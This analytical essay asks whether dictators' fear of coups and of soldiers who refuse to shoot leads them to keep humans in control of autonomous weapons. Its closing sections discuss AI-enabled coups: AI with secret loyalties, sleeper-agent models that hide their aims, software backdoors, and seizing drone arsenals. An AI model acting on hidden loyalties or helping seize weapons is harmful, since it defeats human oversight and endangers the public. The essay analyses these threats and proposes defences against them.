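# Whether authoritarian militaries have their own reasons to keep humans in control of lethal force

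## What does it mean for a military to keep humans in control of lethal force?

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human help. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on the subject, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed simple versions since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm when there are too many for the crew to handle. Newer weapons use image recognition to find tanks or aircraft. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much autonomy to allow, mostly in terms of law and ethics. A common view in Western defence circles is that dictatorships will allow the most, because they have fewer legal scruples and less faith in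 their own soldiers.

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, gave a clear early version of that answer. Speaking to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he offered "a hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they think people are the weak link and "cannot be trusted". His only evidence was the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a planned network that would join sensors to precision weapons and, by his account, run without people. A year later, in a talk recorded in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he cited the same evidence but said only that such regimes "may gravitate towards more delegation to machines".

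That is weak support, because a Soviet plan shows, at most, what Soviet planners wanted, not that they distrusted their soldiers. A need for speed would explain the plan just as well. Work himself made an exception for speed on the American side. He told the Brookings audience that the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has had an automatic mode since 1986 because nobody can plot 60 missiles by hand when they arrive at two or three times the speed of sound.

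In Task & Purpose's 2026 article *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US general Ross Coffman says the militaries of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gives the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it senses movement. A landmine does something similar, and another retired officer points out in the article that the US military has long used landmines.

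The China specialist Elsa Kania, like Work, assumes that the regime doesn't trust its people with much discretion, but they disagree about whether machines solve that problem or might also act unexpectedly. Peck's *Killer Robots Using AI Could Transform Warfare. And China Might Hate That* quotes her argument about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA's command culture puts centralised control first, she writes, and a military that hesitates to give latitude to its own people will hesitate even more to give it to machines. She allows that the PLA may one day trust AI more than humans, but thinks it could still struggle to control such an unpredictable technology.

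Kania's thesis, taken a step further, is that regime security gives authoritarian militaries their own reason to keep humans in control of lethal force. Regime security means the survival of a ruler or ruling party against coups, mutiny, revolt and elite rivals. Testing this thesis requires care with the words "humans", "control" and "reason", because each can mean several things.

### One drone, three arrangements

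The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition is widely used instead. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

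Most public debate uses a looser vocabulary, in which a human is in, on or out of "the loop". For example, Horowitz describes a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then crashes into its target, that looks for Russian tanks. After a soldier launches it, it flies to the area and switches on its seeker, and an algorithm checks images until it finds a match. The drone then destroys the tank, and nobody can recall it, so the human is out of the loop. If the drone had a video link and chose a tank and started its attack while an operator watched and could call it off, the operator would be on the loop. If it had to wait for the operator to look at the picture and approve that particular attack, the operator would be in the loop.

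The hardware can be identical in all three cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. An outsider inspecting the drone could not tell which rule its users followed, and a change of orders could loosen the rule overnight. Enemy jamming can also reduce human control during a flight. Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones continue to the target on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, so an operator may lose the veto they had at the start.

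Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the human exercises judgment. A US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons said, in a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgment. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) likewise warns that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that Task & Purpose confirmed. That is about one target every three minutes. Many people can review targets in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, but at that pace a signature alone is weak evidence that someone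 exercised judgment.

Human control means that people can decide on, supervise and stop a use of lethal force, with enough information and time for their decision to matter. The presence of a person is not enough. Democracies often fall short of this demanding standard, which is relevant when judging China or Russia by it.

### Which decision, and whose?

People can control lethal force at three levels, by deciding whether to fight, what to attack, and when to fire. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes how people working through a chain of command traditionally ranked targets, approved attacks and put them in order. Machines can take over one level without taking over the others. Even a drone with no communications link to an operator attacks because somebody decided earlier to launch it.

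Work gave the Brookings audience an example from the Pacific War. Before an attack on the Japanese fleet off Saipan, the air group commander of the carrier *Lexington* told his pilots to go for a carrier if they saw one, and otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, then a destroyer, then the auxiliaries. Work said that the US would give autonomous machines this kind of list, and that a human who designates the targets and sets the priorities is in control. That may be right, but the machine would still choose which ship to hit and when. It also isn't clear that "any carrier you find" is narrow enough to count as a specific target group under the Pentagon's own directive, which gives examples such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". Work expected autocracies to automate everything, yet he called this arrangement human control, so a comparison of regimes has to apply the same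 standard to both sides.

Decisions made early can also become outdated. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes before, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. A human chose to attack the formation, but it no longer exists, which leaves open whether the swarm should hunt down the tanks one by one.

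Software can influence the choice of targets without firing a weapon. A decision-support system analyses information and proposes options to a commander, who gives the order. Horowitz worries about these systems more than about drones at the front. He argues that soldiers have training and procedures that teach them when to doubt a machine, which senior leaders often lack.

People who promise that "a human decides" seldom say which human. It might be the ruler, a general at headquarters or the soldier at the weapon. It might also be a group. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command, the unit's Communist Party committee votes on major decisions in the PLA's ground forces, with exceptions for emergencies. The political officer is the committee's secretary and the commander is its deputy secretary.

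The difference between the ruler's control and the soldier's judgment matters a great deal to an authoritarian regime. Ruler's control is the top leadership's ability to decide on a use of force and to stop it, whether people or machines carry it out. The soldier's judgment is the discretion of the person at the weapon, including whether to fire at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the fact that operators "may refuse unethical orders" as one of the restraints on traditional weapons. Advocates of human control usually want to preserve the possibility of refusal, but a ruler who may one day order troops to clear a public square has a strong reason to eliminate it.

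A regime can therefore value human control at the top of the chain of command and be indifferent or hostile to it at the bottom. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that some Chinese military theorists expect AI to improve the PLA's centralised decision-making immeasurably, while autonomous systems gradually replace the humans on the front line. A military that did this could truthfully say that humans remained in command.

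Autonomy's effect on the ruler's own control depends on the weapon. A drone that takes orders only from the capital and can be recalled probably strengthens that control, but while a drone that nobody can recall is in flight, the ruler has no more control over it than over a patrol with a broken radio.

Who "the ruler" is also varies. In a party regime such as China's, an organisation commands the army through committees and appointments. *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* (Lim, 2024) traces repeated Chinese military reforms to two lasting faults in that arrangement, too much delegation and too little oversight. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual example of a personalist regime, in which power rests with one leader and a trusted circle, and institutions do little to constrain him.

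### What would count as evidence

A regime may have a reason to keep humans in control of lethal force, its officers may write that it does so, and its forces may actually do so. Discussions of China and Russia constantly mix up these three claims, though the evidence for each is different.

Evidence about incentives comes from a regime's structure and history, specifically who could overthrow it and how its rulers have guarded against them (which scholars call coup-proofing). This evidence can establish that a motive exists, but not that anyone acts on it.

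Stated doctrine is easy to find but hard to interpret. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on an article in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, which held that "final decisions rest with human commanders" because AI makes errors nobody can trace and a machine can't be held accountable. A democratic army could have published the same text, and neither reason concerns the Party's safety. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, counted the PLA Daily articles that explicitly assert the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The editors clearly want officers to absorb the message, but the count doesn't show why. The leadership may value human commanders, or officers may have begun to rely on their software. The same analysis interprets the recent purges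 of senior officers as a sign of distrust in human commanders, and the turn to AI as an attempt to compensate for them, which is closer to Work's view than to Kania's.

Official phrases can also cover different degrees of control. China calls at the UN for weapons to stay under human control, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China's position fits a human on the loop better than a human who approves every attack. American doctrine can change too. A week after the June 2026 memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would limit the risks if a revised directive curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

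The best evidence would be how militaries use these weapons, but little is known about that. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, is autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved. But this is an enemy's description, and, as the Altius shows, a weapon's capability is a poor guide to the rules for its use. The best-known case is disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats drone attacks on retreating forces in Libya as one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets without direct human control. Just Security more cautiously notes that a UN report raised the possibility, that some analysts concluded the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had acted autonomously there, and that its manufacturer denies it. Outsiders will know less about the PLA than about the US military, and even for the US military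 Just Security finds no report that it deploys fully autonomous offensive weapons and no direct official statement that it does not.

The most useful evidence for the thesis would be human control that puts an army at a disadvantage in battle but makes political sense. For example, an army might require approval from above even when jamming and a fast-moving enemy make the delay dangerous, tighten its rules after a coup scare, or control units near the capital more closely than units at a distant front. Those choices are hard to explain without regime security. Internal documents that give loyalty as the reason would also help. So would evidence that an autocracy gives its machines less freedom than a democracy with similar technology and the same tactical problem.

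The thesis would be weaker if a regime bought machines for exactly the jobs where it doubted that soldiers would obey. It would also be weaker if autocracies gave their weapons as much autonomy as the technology allowed, at the same pace as everyone else, or if they stopped requiring approval from above as soon as a serious war began.

Much of the evidence does not help decide between Work's view and Kania's. Horowitz points out that militaries of every kind want weapons that work and are conservative about ones that may not, so we would expect any government to be cautious with immature technology. A ruler who personally reserves the order to launch nuclear missiles shows an interest in the ruler's own control, which implies almost nothing about whether a drone operator in a trench will keep control. A regime might also keep tight central control of its nuclear missiles while automating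 the front line, in which case Work and Kania would each be right about a different part of the same army.

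## Why would a ruler who fears the army keep lethal decisions in few hands?

The idea that regime security favours human control starts from an old problem in political science called the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat foreign enemies and rebels, but an army that strong can also remove the ruler. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) introduces the problem with Machiavelli's warning that a prince cannot trust an able mercenary captain, who will pursue his own greatness, and that a poor one will ruin him.

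Dictators have reason to fear the army. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of those changes broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

The army becomes more dangerous to a ruler who relies on it against the population. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the numbers to stop an uprising of tens of thousands. Svolik, in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that whatever enables soldiers to crush the opposition also enables them to act against the regime. In Cuba in the 1930s, the army became indispensable for keeping order. When President Gómez vetoed a bill to expand its role in rural schools in 1936, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress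 complied because it expected a coup otherwise.

Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, underequipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied President Ben Ali's orders to help them, and Ben Ali fled. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* treats such a refusal as a distinct form of disloyalty, because soldiers can bring down a ruler by not defending him. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because they might refuse in this way. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the old one.

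McMahon and Slantchev put the dilemma into a formal model and conclude that the usual version of it is wrong. A simplified form, which leaves out differences in generals' competence, goes as follows. A ruler gives a general forces of strength *m*. A loyal general enjoys a share *b* of the full benefits of power, which are worth 1, provided that he defeats an outside threat of strength *T*. A general who attempts a coup pays a cost *c* and has to beat the ruler's own guard, of strength 1. He then faces the same outside threat, but he keeps everything if he wins. In each fight, a side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. A coup therefore pays if

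*m*/(*m* + *T*) × [*m*/(*m* + 1) − *b*] > *c*

Suppose that *m* is 4, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Against a threat of strength 1, the left side is 0.32, so the general rebels. Against a threat of strength 20, it is about 0.07, so he stays loyal, because an enemy would probably overrun any state he seized. In this model, a grave threat makes the army safer for the ruler, as long as the ruler knows how grave it is. But if the generals know more about the enemy than the ruler does, the ruler may pay for an army strong enough to meet a large threat when the threat is actually small. The generals can then stage a coup with little risk of losing the state to the enemy.

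Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has different interests and often better information. *Preventive Repression* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a ruler's security agencies, which can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense or to enrich themselves through corruption. A principal can select agents carefully, monitor them, reward or punish them, and delegate fewer decisions to them. In an army, for example, a colonel who needs permission to move his tanks has less power to abuse.

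### How coup-proofing limits delegation

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. Officers in Arab states attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Quinlivan lists five elements: reliance on family, ethnic and religious loyalties; a parallel military; several security agencies that watch the army and one another; technical expertise in the regular army; and the money to pay for these. Other writers add political officers, limits on communication and requiring approval from the top. These techniques restrict delegation in different ways, and some hardly restrict it at all.

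A parallel military is a second army that reports to the ruler outside the defence ministry. It needs to be strong enough to stop disloyal units near the capital, but not to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia put garrisons of its National Guard, which recruits from loyal tribes, between the capital and the regular army. Under this arrangement, no ordinary commander has authority over all the forces that a large operation needs, so only the ruler can combine them. In an extreme case, Iraq's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without the knowledge of the army's chief of staff, by his own account.

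Rulers also need protection from the forces that guard them. In 1984 Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, was recovering from an illness and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded four brigades of the parallel military in Damascus, and Asad had to bring other loyal units into the city to face them. After a standoff that lasted for weeks, Asad sent his brother abroad and shrank the force.

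Promotion for loyalty is harder to classify. Quinlivan describes rulers who fill sensitive posts with relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers who fear coups also deliberately hold back officers who have proved themselves in combat, since an officer who wins battles can also lead a conspiracy. McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They argue that competence costs a ruler nothing while troops and equipment are expensive, so it is better to give a capable general a smaller army than to give a large one to a loyal but incompetent general who would waste it.

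The evidence on how Russia promotes officers is mixed. CNA's *The Future of Russia's Military Elite* (2026) finds that combat experience generally speeds promotion to senior command, while Washington Monthly (2026) describes a personnel system that still runs on patronage and bribery. Both could be true, since an officer may need a patron as well as a war record. Promoting loyal officers doesn't necessarily limit delegation, because a ruler might allow officers he trusts to make decisions he would forbid to others.

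Political officers limit delegation more directly, because they are a second authority inside the unit. According to Washington Monthly, they enforce loyalty to the state, run political education and look after morale, and regular officers often resent them for dividing command. A commander who shares authority with a political officer can't easily act alone, either in battle or in a plot against the ruler.

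Rulers also restrict communication. Talmadge expects a regime that fears coups to discourage officers from talking to their counterparts in other units, because "the same conversations that convey battlefield reports could plot coups". Two neighbouring commanders who can't talk to each other have to coordinate through headquarters, so headquarters makes the decision. Officers also learn not to send their superiors bad news. According to one account that Quinlivan cites, Asad ran Syria largely through outgoing phone calls, and only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him.

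The most direct limit is to require approval from the top for orders. Talmadge describes such regimes as leaving officers in the field almost no authority, even over tactics. The ruler may command important units personally, rotate officers so that they don't form bonds with their troops, and restrict live-fire exercises, especially near the capital.

All this reduces fighting power. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guards and two divisions in reserve, and sent its first wave into battle with older tanks. Syria's choice looks like a regime giving up military strength for its own safety, though it also had a military reason, since it planned to use the reserve to exploit a breakthrough.

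Scholars disagree about how much coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2017) cites several studies finding that it makes coups less likely. Erica De Bruin's research (introduced in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*) finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers with counterbalancing forces. But Talmadge notes that an earlier De Bruin paper found no drop in attempts. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly argues that these measures give rulers time without necessarily making officers less inclined to rebel. If so, even a well-protected ruler has reason to remain suspicious of the army.

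### The argument from officers to machines

It is a short step from here to autonomous weapons, and people often take it without argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, for example, asserts that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than democratic ones to hand over consequential decisions. Spelled out, the reasoning might be:

1. Rulers who fear their armies limit what officers can do with lethal force on their own authority.
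2. They do so because an officer whom they cannot fully trust or watch might use that force in ways they did not choose.
3. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself might also use force in ways they did not choose.
4. Rulers cannot keep software in line as they do a colonel. They cannot punish or promote it, and no informer can report what it is planning.
5. An error by such software could start a war that the ruler did not want.
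6. So a ruler who will not let a colonel act alone has at least as much reason not to let software do so, and should leave the decision to people.

Premise 1 is well supported, but only for some autocracies. Talmadge expects the full set of restrictions where political institutions are weak and the army and the regime have a history of conflict. Her examples are Iraq under much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under its military government of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Personalist rulers are especially vulnerable, because a rival needs to arrest or kill only one person and perhaps his immediate circle.

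Single-party states, by contrast, can be about as safe from coups as stable democracies, so they can train their armies hard and delegate decisions. Talmadge finds initial support for this in a comparison of North and South Vietnam, and also mentions China's performance in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing*, written soon after Xi Jinping consolidated power, argues that China was becoming more personalist but that the army's ingrained subordination to the Party reduced the need for coup-proofing that would weaken the military. Fear of the army is therefore a weaker motive for centralizing lethal decisions in China than a general theory of dictators would suggest. McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that this motive should weaken in any state when a known foreign threat becomes severe.

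Whether premise 3 holds depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically and a short-range drone on a distant border both make choices that nobody reviewed, but neither can reach the presidential palace. A ruler worried about a coup should care most about weapons that are mobile, useful against people and buildings, and close to the capital. Most of what an army would like to automate first, such as air defence or attacks on enemy tanks, poses little danger to the regime.

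Premise 4 is literally true but proves less than it seems to. Rulers use informers because a colonel can hide his intentions. Engineers can run software through thousands of tests, record everything it does, and replace it if they dislike the results. A ruler can't test or monitor a colonel that thoroughly. Tests don't reveal everything, though. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that advanced AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that not even the harshest state can threaten an AI into confession or compliance, and that "machine loyalty" would be no loyalty at all in human terms. These warnings concern very capable future systems and apply much less to a drone that matches camera images against pictures of tanks.

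A ruler can still punish, promote and spy on the people behind the software, including the programmers, the contractor who supplies updates and the officer who loads the target list. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human control takes more than a person in the loop, because a supplier whose system sets the limits of an operation has taken over part of the decision. The paper is about states in general, but the point should alarm a ruler who fears coups, because the supplier then needs watching as well as the army.

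Premise 5 gives democracies the same reason for caution, because nobody wants an accidental war. It would help the thesis only if such a war were especially dangerous for an autocrat, and the evidence on that is mixed. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, parts of the regular army near Basra rose against Saddam Hussein, and much of the local population joined them. Quinlivan considers the uprisings of that spring the greatest threat the regime faced. But Saddam survived, and so did Asad after Syria's defeats. McMahon and Slantchev also cite two studies in which coups were less likely during wars and crises.

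Coup-proofing splits up the armed forces so that trouble in one part doesn't spread to the rest. If a colonel rebels with his regiment, for example, the guard is there to stop them. But if the regiment and the guard run the same targeting software, a bad update or a successful hacker could affect both at once, which should worry a coup-proofed regime in particular. A ruler could respond by keeping people in charge, but could also buy two different systems.

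### Does distrust of officers carry over?

The weakest step is from premises 2 and 3 to the conclusion. The phrase "in ways they did not choose" covers both mutiny and mistakes, but rulers restrict officers mainly because officers may want power. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, every general is assumed to be willing to seize power if he could be sure of success. Without that assumption, the general never rebels, however many troops he has. A targeting program may hit the wrong building, but it has no ambition to seize power.

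Almost all of the evidence on coup-proofing concerns soldiers' ambition. Saddam built a second army because he feared the first might turn on him, not because he thought it might misidentify targets. So the history of coup-proofing doesn't by itself show that the same rulers will distrust software.

Kania's version of the argument avoids this problem because she says the PLA is reluctant to tolerate uncertainty, and that reluctance would apply to unpredictable software as much as to an unpredictable colonel. But her version needs evidence that regimes centralise because they dislike uncertainty, and Talmadge's and Quinlivan's cases mostly show that they centralise because they fear coups. A regime might well have both motives. They would be hard to tell apart from how it treats its officers, and would lead to different choices only when it had to decide whether to let machines use lethal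 force.

Some of a ruler's distrust of the army still extends to autonomous weapons, because an ambitious person could use them to seize power. Quinlivan explains that the more units a coup needs, the more the conspirators have to communicate and the more likely the security services are to catch them. A colonel who wants 2,000 soldiers to follow him into the capital takes a risk with everyone he approaches, but if he controls 2,000 armed drones, he may not have to persuade anyone. Forethought similarly points out that even dictators have had to rely on other people, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that restraint.

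The fewer people a weapon needs, the more it matters who commands it. A ruler who fears the army therefore has a strong reason to decide personally who can activate autonomous weapons, change their targets or update their software. But this doesn't give him a reason to have a human approve each attack. He could do everything coup-proofing requires by keeping the activation codes in the palace, and still let the weapons choose their own targets after release.

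The same premises could also give a ruler reason to prefer machines to officers. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that a ruler worried about officers' ambition might prefer a weapon that has none. Rulers who fear coups still have reason to keep authority over autonomous weapons in few hands, and to keep those weapons away from anyone who might turn them on the capital. But this doesn't establish that they have reason to keep humans in control of lethal force.

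### Central command and judgment at the weapon

Rulers who guard against coups often give up human judgment at the weapon to get central command. In Talmadge's account, armies that fight well give field commanders real authority, train them realistically and encourage them to share information. A ruler who fears a coup removes much of this discretion long before anyone offers him an autonomous weapon.

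A lieutenant ordered to shell a column of trucks may see that they are carrying refugees. In a decentralised army, he can wait, warn the neighbouring unit and report what he sees. In a heavily coup-proofed one, he has no authority to change the order and no direct line to the neighbouring unit, and he has learned that superiors punish people who bring unwelcome news. Humans make every decision, but this falls short of human control because the general who has the authority to change the order never hears about the refugees.

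A ruler can personally approve an invasion or an air strike on a foreign capital, but not thousands of targets in a few days. For that many targets, he must accept delay, let subordinates decide, or issue detailed rules in advance for others to carry out. If he distrusts his subordinates, he will find the rules attractive, and software can follow them without using any discretion. His desire for central command could therefore lead to more automation at the front.

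The two goods conflict most sharply when an officer refuses to shoot. Ben Ali lost the presidency because General Ammar used his own judgment. A ruler who studied that case would have good reason to keep the decision to shoot for himself rather than leave it to a general.

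## Would the same ruler rather trust machines than soldiers?

A ruler gains little by keeping the decision to shoot if the troops won't carry it out. On 18 May 1989, the leaders of the Beijing Military Region told Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army into the capital, with weapons and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to enforce martial law against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Xu refused, and a military court tried him for it. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

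The transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) records Xu's reasons. He had told his superiors that the protests were a political movement that needed a political solution, and that if force was necessary, the police should be enough. He said that the battle lines are clear in combat, but that in this task "good people and bad people are mixed together". His superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. He telephoned the order to his army's political commissar but would not take part himself.

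A regime can survive one general's refusal to obey. Xu's refusal didn't stop the crackdown, because the army went into Beijing without him. Much of the prosecution's evidence of harm consisted of foreign press reports and leaflets from the square that called him a hero.

A regime may not survive a refusal by the whole high command. In the summer of 2024, Bangladesh's long-time prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, imposed curfews to stop mass protests. Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal (2024), in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*, report that her army chief met his generals the night before she fled, and that they decided troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. He then told her office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. The next day, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), crowds approached her residence and she escaped to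 India in a military helicopter. Within hours, the army chief announced an interim government.

Refusals also spread from one unit to another. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, a deputy defence minister ordered the paratroop commander Pavel Grachyov to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who was leading the resistance. By Grachyov's own account in The Moscow Times (2011), he and all his deputies refused, though they knew they would face a military tribunal if the plotters won. He then telephoned the commander of the KGB's elite Alpha unit, who agreed not to carry out the order either. Few units changed sides, and the coup failed largely because armed units did nothing.

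### Machines in place of enforcers

Tom Malinowski, writing for Human Rights Watch (2012), used the Moscow coup and the falls of Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt to warn about autonomous weapons. He asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any group of more than five people. He wrote that such a ruler would have "an army that will never refuse an order".

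Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, gave the argument a theoretical basis in Duck of Minerva in 2016. She drew on the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who argue that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in office. A ruler who depends on violence has to satisfy the people who carry it out, with money, status or other goods. They are also corruptible, jealous and fickle, so the arrangement is never secure. Roff suggested that a ruler could link autonomous weapons to systems that track people's movements and online activity and recognise their faces. He would then need fewer enforcers and could pay them less. He might even frighten the rest of his coalition into supporting him instead of buying their support.

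Roff considered the objection that this is science fiction because every regime needs institutions staffed by people. She answered that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that could do without human enforcers, so past regimes are a poor guide. She conceded that people might eventually rise up against automated violence, but thought some regimes might survive by it, particularly those living on oil or foreign aid, and that others would copy them.

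Coup-proofing does little to stop soldiers from refusing to shoot, since an army too divided to organise a coup can still stay in its barracks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that automation weakens the security forces' power both to bring down a government and to refuse its orders.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups takes the argument furthest. It describes a workforce of AI systems, including robots that replace soldiers, that obeys only one leader. Forethought does not expect this to happen automatically, because people will press for military systems to obey the law as well as the commander. But it thinks a head of state could use his formal position as commander-in-chief to demand obedience, especially in a crisis, when there is less time for scrutiny. Much of the scrutiny Forethought describes comes from courts, legislatures and the public, so an autocrat who has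 already subdued all three would meet less resistance.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has raised the same possibility as a danger. Business Today (2026) reported him saying that soldiers can question unlawful commands, but that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones. The Decoder describes the worry in his January 2026 essay as too few "fingers on the button". A ruler who has just lost the support of his generals might want such drones mainly because so few people are needed to control them.

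This argument is stronger than Robert Work's hypothesis that authoritarian regimes automate because they think people are the weak link, because it is specific about what the regime fears and when. It also fits the suggestion that Chinese leaders want AI partly to replace officers they distrust. But Roff called her premises hypotheticals, and the scenarios Forethought published in April 2025 require AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

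The argument also gives a ruler a reason to remove the soldier who might refuse, which is different from a reason to let the machine decide. If an armed drone over a square fires only when someone in the palace orders it to, the soldier is gone but a human still decides whether to fire.

A reader's comment below Roff's post describes how this could work with much simpler technology. Even if riot-control robots needed a lot of remote supervision, they could require fewer operators than the police they replaced, and digital records would show what each operator did. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. Because no officer would be in danger, the robots could use less lethal force and create fewer martyrs. Such a system would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot, yet it would be designed to stop that human from refusing.

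### Who else might control the machines?

A ruler has to worry about coups as well as soldiers who refuse to shoot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that a dictator could build a totally loyal automated army and police force and use it to suppress uprisings. But it adds that automated militaries could also make coups more likely, because someone else might take control of the machines through political subversion, a software backdoor, instructions added by an insider, or a cyberattack.

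*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists three possible perpetrators of an AI-enabled coup: the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, and people who gain access illicitly. The people with privileged access are probably the most serious threat to a ruler today. An army of machines replaces many of its riflemen with engineers, suppliers and technicians, who can also refuse orders.

Support troops can help remove a ruler, as they did in Madagascar. In October 2025, an army unit called CAPSAT joined protests against President Andry Rajoelina and urged other forces to refuse "orders to shoot". DW's *Madagascar* (2025) explains that CAPSAT is not a front-line combat unit but runs personnel, logistics and technical services. It had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, and a risk analyst told DW that he had tried to put loyalists in other units to prevent a repeat. *Madagascar protests*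 (Taha, 2025) reports that he fled and that a CAPSAT colonel announced on national radio that the unit had taken power. A president with a drone army would still need a unit like CAPSAT to charge the batteries, repair the aircraft and install the updates.

The makers of the machines gain power too. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) argues that robotic warfare moves the source of state power from citizens to firms. It describes an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade overran Russian positions and cleared mines with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. The assault shows that machines can take soldiers out of danger, but soldiers still piloted the ground vehicles and drones from elsewhere, so it doesn't show that a state can do without them.

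A supplier or programmer could also build in one of the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to insert into a prominent system unnoticed. It expects the danger to grow once AI systems do most of the work of building other AI systems, since fewer people will then be able to notice. A ruler who hired auditors to look for hidden loyalties would have to trust the auditors.

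Hacking does not require anyone to be disloyal. Forethought points out that an attacker would not need to capture the whole arsenal, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Seizing some machines and disabling the rest might be enough.

Forethought proposes four defences: buying from several suppliers, dividing command of the weapons among different officers, requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and fitting an off-switch that does not depend on the AI. A ruler would probably welcome the first two, which resemble the divided armies of Syria and Saudi Arabia. He would like the third less if his own orders needed approval. The off-switch would allow whoever holds it to disarm the regime.

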